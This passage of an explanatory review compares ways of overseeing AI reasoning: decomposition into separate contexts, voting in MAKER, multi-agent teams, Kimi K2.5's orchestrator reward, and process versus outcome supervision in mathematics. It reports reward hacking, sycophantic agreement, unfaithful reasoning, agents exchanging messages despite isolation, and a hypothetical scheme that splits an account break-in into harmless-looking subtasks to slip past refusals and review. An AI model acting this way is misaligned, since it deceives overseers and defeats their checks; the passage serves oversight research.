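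The bias figures average two different tests. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A," which had little effect on any of the three methods. In the other, the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct. Accuracy then fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with sub-questions answered in one call, and 9.2 with sub-questions answered in separate contexts. It fell by 16.6 points when the model was given worked examples and answered immediately, so reasoning within a single context made the model easier to mislead.

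Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the three measures and combined them with equal weight. On that combined score, answering sub-questions in one call beat chain of thought, but someone worried mainly about hidden bias would rank chain of thought higher. Answering sub-questions in separate contexts came first on all three measures, so it would rank first under any weighting.

However, the method with separate contexts also used a different instruction. The prompt for its last call told the model to defer on all matters to the sub-answers, which it described as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy", although the same model had just written them. The published prompts for the other two methods contain no such instruction. Some of the extra sensitivity to truncation and errors may therefore come from the instruction, which might also have helped the model resist the user's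 suggestion. Giving the same instruction to the model that answers its sub-questions in one call would show how much of the gain depends on separation. Separation probably still explains much of the drop in bias, because the user's suggestion can't influence the model in calls that leave it out.

### The price of a separate context

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. With 1,200 questions, this is probably a real difference, unlike the 0.4 points between the first two methods. Answering immediately after seeing worked examples gave 79.7% accuracy. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that and separate contexts added only 2.1, so the separation removed about two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning.

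The loss varied between datasets. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, because they suit decomposition. On these, answering sub-questions in separate contexts beat answering immediately by 6 and 4 points. The gain was less than a point on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA the method scored 85.7% against 88.0% for immediate answers. Three hundred questions are too few to be sure of a gap that small, but the pattern fits a later criticism in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) that the method applies mainly to tasks that decompose naturally.

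Some of the downside comes from sub-questions that make no sense on their own. The prompt included an instruction not to write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that was, because the separate model call that answered the sub-question would not include the original problem. The model sometimes did so anyway. A call that lacked the necessary context was supposed to return "Unknown," and the model might then ask the same question again.

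To supply the missing context, the prompt had the model quote whole passages from the original question where necessary, but this also copies any misleading remarks in those passages. To keep a bias out, a designer has to know which parts of the question are bias and which are information. That is easy when an experimenter has planted an opinion, but much harder when a user's description of their symptoms already leans towards one diagnosis.

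### Two ways around the sub-answers

The calls that answer sub-questions are isolated, but the call that writes the sub-questions and the call that gives the final answer both see the original question.

Suppose the person asking about iron supplements says they are sure iron will help. The first call might generate two questions, one about what benefits trials have found and one about how soon they appear, but none about side effects. Separate calls whose prompts leave out the user's belief could answer both questions accurately, and the review would still be one-sided.

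In the last call, the model can also ignore the sub-answers and answer the question about the two bands from memory. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this kind of route a direct shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged the risk but expected it to do less harm than bias in the reasoning itself.

One of the paper's samples shows both problems. The question was when you should watch out for vampires, and the sensible choice was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model wrote sub-questions about what folklore holds, and so largely accepted the premise. In separate calls, it answered that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, that the moon affects them, and that one should watch out during a new moon. In the last call, it chose "in dark places," which none of the sub-answers had mentioned. Perhaps it reasoned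 that moonless nights are dark. A reader can see that the choice doesn't follow from the sub-answers but can't tell how the model reached it.

Developers can prevent the shortcut by withholding the question from the last call, so that the answer has to come through the written text. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer from a chain of thought of limited length without seeing the question again. On average, these models scored about 3 to 4 points below similar models that could see it. But the model that writes the text still sees the question and any hint in it, so it could choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit.

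### Less bias is not the same as more openness

A model can do well on the hint test by ignoring the hint, without becoming any better at reporting what influences it. Answering sub-questions in separate contexts made the suggested answer influence the model less often, but it still lowered the score by 9.2 points, and the record of sub-questions still did not mention the suggestion.

In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the methods on 600 questions about philosophy, politics and language research, in which users first introduced themselves and their views. A model unaffected by those views would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought, 5.2% when it answered sub-questions in one call, and 14.7% when it answered them in separate contexts.

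Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as another success. In its chain of thought, the model often reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, so the influence was not hidden. When it answered sub-questions in separate contexts, it probably agreed with the user less because the sub-questions left out who the user was. The researchers concluded that the result was not clear evidence that the method makes reasoning more faithful or would remedy flattery.

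### What a changed answer can mean

The editing tests are also indirect. In one sample, a chain of thought correctly explained that a full moon has no supernatural effects. The test then inserted the false claim that a full moon turns people into wolves or werewolves. The model went on to dismiss a different belief about the moon as an urban myth and concluded that nothing special happens, so its answer stayed the same. The test counts this as a failure to rely on the reasoning, although most people would want the model to ignore the mistake.

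Separate contexts make such recoveries less likely. In later calls, the model has little to check a wrong sub-answer against, and in the last call it was told to trust it. Some of the rise from 9.6% to 33.6% may therefore come from the model getting worse at recovering from errors. This makes the written steps more informative to an overseer, but it also makes the final answer more vulnerable to mistakes in them.

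Even 33.6% is far from full reliance on the stated reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If they are right, at most about half of those errors changed the answer.

Later work found that how often a model follows an error in its reasoning depends heavily on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered a step in reasoning that had led the model Gemma 2 9B to a correct answer, then made the model continue from there. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. In a matched comparison, difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often overall.

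Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle in which every step has a known correct answer. The model tracks four letters as they swap boxes and writes down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the later steps and the answer followed from it. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the change 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, 97 to 100%. Across 25 open models, the correlation between following the change and writing correct steps was 0.99. Larger models also followed the change more often when Xin counted only problems they had solved correctly up to that point, so the measure does not merely track accuracy. None of the capable models did better than chance on four or more swaps without writing the steps.

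A low score can mean that the model could answer without its reasoning, that it detected the error, or that it was too weak to follow the steps. The 2023 comparison avoids part of this problem because all three methods used the same model and questions. It still can't distinguish a model that relies more on its reasoning from one that is less able to correct errors in it. Researchers could test the measures, as *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes. They would edit a model so that they know which fact it relies on, then check how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

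These scores also don't measure whether a reader would catch a model misbehaving. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers should support that claim separately from the claim that the reasoning is faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that people could discard answers whose reasoning revealed reward hacking or flattery, but left it to later work to show this is possible.

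### No repetition on reasoning models

No published work appears to have repeated this experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave such models hints and examined their ordinary chains of thought, but mentions the decomposition result only as earlier work. Separate contexts have since become common for another purpose. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how the coding agent Claude Code hands tasks to sub-agents with their own contexts, which saves space and keeps irrelevant material out of the main conversation.

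*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) comes closer to the 2023 question. It compares an agent that filters web search results in its own context, where it tends to rationalize what it has already done, with a filter that runs in an isolated context. On 50 queries with GPT-4o, the isolated filter removed irrelevant pages more effectively. This supports the idea that a model judges more fairly when it cannot see its own history, but the experiment did not measure faithfulness.

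Repeating the experiment on the original questions might not reveal much. A current model probably knows which of the two bands is older, so cutting its reasoning short would rarely change the answer under any method. Xin's results suggest that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, its answer already depends heavily on an ordinary chain of thought, which would leave less room for separate contexts to improve faithfulness. The protection against hints seems more likely to carry over to newer models, since it depends on what each call receives, not on the model's capability. It would still fail wherever the first call writes the hint into its sub-questions.

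## Long chains of small steps in current AI agents

The question about two bands took a handful of model calls. AI agents, in which a model takes actions such as searching the web or running code and then responds to the results, now often take hundreds or thousands of steps on a single task. Over that many steps, even rare errors become a serious problem. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

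$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

One remedy is to try each step three times and keep the majority's answer. If a single try is right with probability $p = 0.99$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 0.9997, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9997^{100} \approx 0.97$$

For three times the cost, the failure rate falls from 63% to 3%.

This improvement depends heavily on the votes' errors being independent. Suppose a tenth of the errors occur on steps that the model gets wrong every time, and that these are one step in 1,000. Only $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of the chains contain no such step, and extra votes can't fix the other 10%. Elicit's original pipeline had errors like this when its answering step received the wrong paragraph. A hundred votes on that paragraph would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

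### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to complete more than a million dependent steps. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero.

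MAKER gives every move its own call:

1. The call receives the rules, a general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. It returns the next move and the positions after that move.
3. A program discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.
5. The program passes the winning positions and move to the next call, which sees none of the earlier history.

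To work out how large $k$ must be, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If a vote is right with probability $p$, the right answer wins a step with probability $p^k / (p^k + (1-p)^k)$. The chance of getting all $s$ steps right is therefore

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead at each step gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with 20 disks, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step.

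The expected cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)}$$

where $c$ is the price of one response and $v$ is the share of responses that survive the discarding. The factor $2p-1$ comes from following the right answer's lead. Each vote raises it by one with probability $p$ and lowers it by one with probability $1-p$, so it grows by $2p-1$ per vote on average and takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes to reach $k$.

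If each call makes $m$ moves instead of one, the cost must also be divided by $p^{m-1}$, because two votes count as the same only if they agree on every move. With $p = 0.99$ and the same lead, the puzzle would be about 2.7 times as expensive to solve with calls of 100 moves, and about 23,000 times with calls of 1,000. Small steps therefore make errors cheaper to correct, which is a reason to use them apart from any concern about what a large step might hide.

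Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and required a lead of three votes for each move. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. They had found that more advanced reasoning models made errors at similar rates on single moves, so paying for those models would have brought little benefit. The error rate per move also changed little as they added disks.

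But the errors were not quite independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model answered each one twice and never got the same move wrong both times. At 95% confidence, that result still allows for up to about 300 moves in a million that the model would get wrong twice. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

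Discarding suspect responses helped most with these shared errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Bad formatting was also a warning sign, and fewer moves had two wrong votes when the program discarded badly formatted responses instead of repairing them.

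### What the puzzle supplied

Every call received a strategy that determines the right move from the current positions. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate execution, carrying out a plan, from insight, coming up with one. They also assume that somebody has already decided what counts as a step. A short ordinary program can solve Towers of Hanoi and check every move, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

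In the iron review, a program could easily take votes on whether paper 17 reports a randomized trial. But no two calls would produce the same summary of the remaining trials, so the program would need a rule for which summaries count as agreeing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge this, which adds another step that can go wrong. They also tried having some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where answers are also easy to check.

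They think that splitting work this finely could make AI safer. A call with one narrow job gets little information and can affect little, small models can do most of the work, and agents that run independently have less opportunity to collude. The first two points are close to Ought's case for limiting what each part can hide, and MAKER shows that very small parts can together do a long, exact piece of work. The point about collusion is weaker than it looks, because copies of one model can share a bias or an aim without communicating. Their votes would then agree, and the voting wouldn't reveal why. A vote measures how consistently a model answers, so it can't replace an overseer who can recognize a good answer.

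### Teams of agents compared with one agent

Most systems that divide work among agents have no proven strategy to follow. A typical multi-agent system gives several model-driven agents different roles, such as programmer and tester, and has them exchange messages until they finish. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of such systems working on coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. The records came from seven frameworks running models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Cemri and colleagues found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system and the task.

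They sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the results. For instance, an agent might repeat a completed step or lose track of the conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that these two failures do not arise when each agent holds its own context. It also finds that other failures get worse, or appear for the first time, when agents have private information and work for different people.

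A readable pipeline can also fail because nobody checks it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents estimating a probability. The later agents committed to a confident number without checking whether the earlier ones had provided any real evidence. In another case, agents criticized each other's answers, which led the group to drop a correct minority view. MAKER's voters can't pressure each other this way because they never see each other's answers.

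High failure rates do not show that dividing the work caused the failures, since a single agent might have done just as badly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

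On financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning game, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would turn a score of 50 into 15.

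Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication between agents. A single agent has everything it has seen in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages, which uses up part of a fixed budget and leaves things out. By the study's measure, teams that pooled separate results without checking them amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and a coordinator that checked results first reduced this to 4.4.

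Teams also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, so teams may help less as models improve. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. That statistical model was better at picking the best design, and did so for 87% of the configurations held back to test it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) studied the same question for agents that work with a user, and concluded that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design.

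Towers of Hanoi is about as sequential as a task can be, but handing over the work between calls loses no information, because the positions of 20 disks fit in a short message and, with a known strategy, the next call needs nothing else. This helps explain why MAKER's results seem to conflict with the planning results. MAKER could also use extra votes, while the teams in the planning game had to work out a plan within the same budget as a single agent. A task with many dependent steps can still suit decomposition if a short message captures everything that matters so far and someone already knows how to proceed.

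### Letting the model choose the split

The recursive language models mentioned earlier let the model decide how to divide the work. The system in *Recursive Language Models* stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment, so the model can't see all of it at once. The model starts with only basic facts about the text, such as its length and how it begins. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, and call a model on any number of the pieces. It receives a shortened version of the code's output and continues until it has an answer.

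This works very well on some tasks. One test required the model to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly and 58 when it could write code that called the smaller GPT-5 mini on pieces of the text. The score rose to 76 when those calls could split their work into further calls, up to three levels deep. The text fit easily in GPT-5's context window, so the gain did not come from getting around a length limit.

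Splitting tasks more deeply did not reliably improve results. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on a simpler counting task with one level of calls and 32 with three. It often wrote faulty code, and each added level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken formatting and much higher token use.

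A further experiment measured how much a good split is worth. The problems consisted of many connected sub-problems, and GPT-5.2 tried them in three ways:

| Share of problems solved | Model alone | Model chooses the split | Model gets hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
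| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Scores rose overall but fell sharply in mathematics and computer science. These losses disappeared when the model received advice on dividing the problems. The model could evidently solve many of the pieces but often failed to divide the whole problem well. The relay programmers had the same difficulty, and it is probably greater for problems on which nobody can give such advice. In a separate test, the first attempt at a split strongly affected the final score, although the model often recovered from a bad one.

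Most of these results needed no special training, only a prompt that explained the environment. *Recursive Language Models* also reports training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected runs of a much larger one. The training focused on the top-level call, which writes the code and starts the other calls, on the grounds that answering a sub-question takes little more than general reasoning ability. The small model improved by a median of 28% across four kinds of task that were not in its training. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on checkable final answers taught an even smaller model to split long texts. It trained on texts of 64,000 tokens but could apply the skill to texts of a million.

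### Training the orchestrator and leaving its helpers alone

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train a model to divide work on a much larger scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that decides whether to split a task, creates subagents for the parts, and runs them at the same time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other publicly disclosed case of an industrial system with an orchestrator trained this way.

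Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage, and the orchestrator treats their reports as it would treat search results. Its reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. But an orchestrator can also earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly among them, which Moonshot describes as reward hacking. The middle part therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces the weights on the first two parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero, so that in the end only the final result earns a reward.

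Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, which it measures in critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage $t$, only the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent count. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 20 steps lowers the count to 21, while adding a fourth subagent with a five-step job leaves it at 41. The limit therefore favors splits that save time. On tasks that require searching widely for many items, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy in finding the right items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

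No part of this reward depends on whether a person could check how the task was split. The completion reward is the closest to feedback on steps, but a subagent only has to finish its job, even if the job wasn't sensible or the work was poor, so an orchestrator could earn the reward by assigning trivial jobs.

Keeping the subagents fixed protects part of the system. If Moonshot's method trained the iron pipeline on readers' ratings, the orchestrator might learn to instruct its subagents to find trials with striking results. But the screening subagent would not learn to label a survey as a randomized trial, and a person could read the orchestrator's biased request. A fixed subagent also could not learn to exchange hidden signals with the orchestrator, which is a possible danger when training adjusts both the sender and the receiver of a message. However, the subagents are not process-trained,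 because they come from a model that Moonshot was training partly on outcomes.

Moonshot left the subagents out of training for practical reasons. A right final answer does not mean that every subagent did well, and a wrong one does not mean that they all failed, so training everything together would reward some bad work and punish some good work. It could also make training unstable. Ought had expected developers to train all the parts jointly once they had an overall score, but Moonshot had such a score and chose not to. This suggests that technical difficulty can keep parts separate even when nobody is trying to make them easier to oversee. A better way of assigning credit to each subagent would remove this obstacle.

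### Records that nobody has time to read

The records that Cemri and colleagues read averaged more than 15,000 lines. Someone reading 40 lines a minute would need over six hours for one record. Human annotators examined 150 records closely, and a language model labeled the larger collection. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours on the work. The model's labels agreed well with the human ones, but a reader who relies on them has to trust another model.

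Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, coordinates even more steps, up to 4,000 across as many as 300 subagents. A person who spent a minute on each step would need about 67 hours to review them all. MAKER's run involved more than three million responses, which would take over four working years to read at ten seconds each, but software can check the moves, so nobody has to read them.

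Where software can't check the work, an overseer can read a random sample of the steps. If 5% of the steps share a fault, a sample of 60 will include at least one faulty step about 95% of the time. The same sample size would catch a single bad step among 4,000 only 1.5% of the time, and sampling doesn't help with a flaw that even an expert can't find.

Reviewers can often save time by first checking how the task was split. A recursive language model may make hundreds of calls from a few lines of code, and a person can read those lines to see whether the program covered the whole text and what prompt it used for each piece. But the model writes new code for each run, so approving one run's program gives little assurance about the next. With a fixed pipeline like Elicit's placebo checker, developers can test the same steps on many papers.

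A reader who examined every step separately would still miss some harms. Suppose a user asks an agent to break into a company's accounts. The orchestrator asks one subagent to list the finance department's staff, another to find out how the company formats its email addresses, and a third to write a friendly reminder to renew a password. Each request is ordinary office work. The separate contexts that kept a user's opinion out of the sub-answers also make the plan harder to catch, because the subagent that writes the reminder doesn't know who will receive it or why, and so has no reason to refuse.

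The separation also has to be enforced. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

To catch the plan against the finance department, someone has to compare the original request with the complete set of sub-tasks. This is easy with three sub-tasks, but with 300 subagents, some of which receive instructions only after others have reported back, that person would have to follow much of the project as it develops. Byrnes's airplane auditor faced the same problem when judging a question about bolts.

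## Feedback on steps and feedback on answers in mathematics

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check each line of a school mathematics solution, and software can check the answer, whereas judging the question about bolts takes knowledge of the whole airplane. This makes mathematics the easiest place to compare process-based and outcome-based feedback on the same task. In the main experiments, a model writes its whole solution in a single call, so the steps are lines in a chain of thought, not separate calls.

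### Two ways to label a solution

An outcome-supervised reward model learns from solutions labeled by whether the final answer is right, while a process-supervised reward model learns from labels on the individual steps. In one example problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The answer is 12. Solution A below is a shortened version of what a DeepMind model wrote, and solution B is invented for comparison.

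| | Step | Label based on the answer | Label based on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, answer 12** | Three outings with two changes each make 6 masks a day. | Correct | Correct |
| | There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12. | Correct | Incorrect |
| **B, answer 8** | Three outings with two changes each make 6 masks a day. | Incorrect | Correct |
| | For two days, 6 + 2 = 8. | Incorrect | Incorrect |

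The outcome label is the same for every step of a solution, so it rewards a nonsensical step in A and penalizes a sound one in B. Over many solutions these errors partly cancel out, because B's sound first step also appears in most solutions that reach the correct answer.

Developers use reward models in two ways. They can have a model write, say, 96 solutions and let the reward model pick one, or they can train the model to write solutions that the reward model scores highly. A process-supervised model gives each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, and one common way to score a whole solution is to multiply them:

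$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

If the two steps of solution A get 0.98 and 0.10, the solution scores about 0.10. A good outcome-supervised model might give the same solution 0.95, since the answer is right.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version of the model received feedback only on its final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, learned to imitate those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

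Raters then looked for reasoning mistakes in solutions with correct answers. These mistakes matter most for safety because checking the final answer will never reveal them.

| Training | How the program chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
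| Final answers only | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, then final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Outcome-supervised model only | Outcome-supervised model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

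Outcome feedback produced correct final answers nearly as often as imitation and needed far less labeling, one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a written solution. Uesato and colleagues emphasize the difference in reasoning errors, with a rate of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method.

The 12.4% figure comes from a model that was never trained to imitate human solutions and saw only five worked examples in its prompt. When a model was first trained to imitate human solutions and then trained on final answers, only 3.7% of its right answers rested on faulty reasoning. So the earlier contrast probably has more to do with whether the model started from human steps than with any damage from later training on answers. That later training also lasted at most five rounds.

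The ranges are also wide. The low end is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. Each model's figure is based on about 200 solutions. For the model with 12.4%, both raters found a mistake in about four solutions, and at least one did in about 45. For the model with 3.8%, the numbers were about one and 14. The direction of the difference is probably right, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

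The raters agreed on about 87% of these solutions, but most of the solutions had no mistakes, so two raters who usually found none would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.34. It was about 0.92 on training solutions, where raters looked for the first mistake and many answers were wrong. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, while a mistake behind a right answer can be subtle. Even in arithmetic for children, then, raters had the most trouble agreeing on the mistakes that an answer check misses.

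Finding people who could label steps also took work. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualifying test, and Uesato and colleagues later discarded the labels from four of those 21. They ended up with step labels for 1,560 solutions.

### A judge of answers that learned to judge steps

Training against an outcome-supervised reward model produced the lowest rate of faulty reasoning, 3.4%, although the difference from 3.8% is well within the noise. The result for the model trained this way without imitating human solutions is more telling. Its rate was 5.5%, less than half that of the model trained directly on final answers, even though neither had learned from human step labels.

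Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the outcome-supervised model's predictions with both kinds of label. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels, which the model was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer and check whether the solution reaches it. Such a model would tend to approve the first step of solution B, whatever happens later. A solver trained against it then gets something close to feedback on its steps.

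Sound reasoning also made it easier to know when to trust an answer. When each model could skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, errors on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained to imitate people, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers.

### Eight hundred thousand labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, models built on GPT-4 and many more labels. Their labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver.

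The process-supervised model picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from 1,860 attempts at each, clearly more than the outcome-supervised model or a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of attempts, which fits Ought's concern about searching widely with a flawed measure. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen before, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

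However, the two reward models had learned from different data. Labelers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current process-supervised model had rated highly, because labels on these improved it the most, while the outcome-supervised model learned from a much larger set of ordinary solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which three sets of reward models learned from identical solutions. To save money, they used their large process-supervised model in place of human labelers. One set learned from its labels on steps, another from its labels on whole solutions, and a third from a check of the final answer.

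Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Verdicts on whole solutions came second, ahead of the answer check, because they reject solutions like A. This comparison separates two advantages of step labels, which catch right answers with wrong reasoning and show where a mistake is. The second advantage matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and marking a whole solution wrong gives very little information. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so for sound solutions they gave no more information than a verdict on the whole solution.

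Using a model as the labeler may have favored reward models that resemble it, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. The result also doesn't really conflict with DeepMind's 2022 result. DeepMind had compared roughly a little process supervision with a lot of outcome supervision, and in the smaller experiment these performed about equally well.

Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They did not know how far it would extend beyond mathematics. One reason for caution is that OpenAI showed its labelers the right final answer, and DeepMind had shown its raters a full reference solution. Someone who knows that the answer is 12 has a good reason to look harder at a solution that ends in 8. A person judging the steps of a thirty-year forecast has no such hint, so both studies probably overestimate how well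 people can label steps when nobody knows the result.

### Why DeepSeek went back to answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use step feedback to train its model R1-Zero, though commercial reasons alone should have led developers to adopt it if it also gave better results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Neither depended on what the reasoning contained. Software checked the format, and it checked the answer by comparing it with the known one or by running code against tests.

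For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared their rewards. If solution $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Ignoring the format reward, if four of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training uses that same advantage to make every token of a right solution more likely, including a step like "there are 2 days in a day." Over the whole run, R1-Zero's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

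DeepSeek gave several reasons for not giving feedback on the steps. It suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It had also seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training, and retraining those reward models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct, and it concluded that using a learned model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking."

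Steps are hard to define, which is a valid objection to process feedback. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens for one problem, including revisions and abandoned attempts. An error that the model later corrects may be part of good reasoning, and it is unclear how a labeler should mark it.

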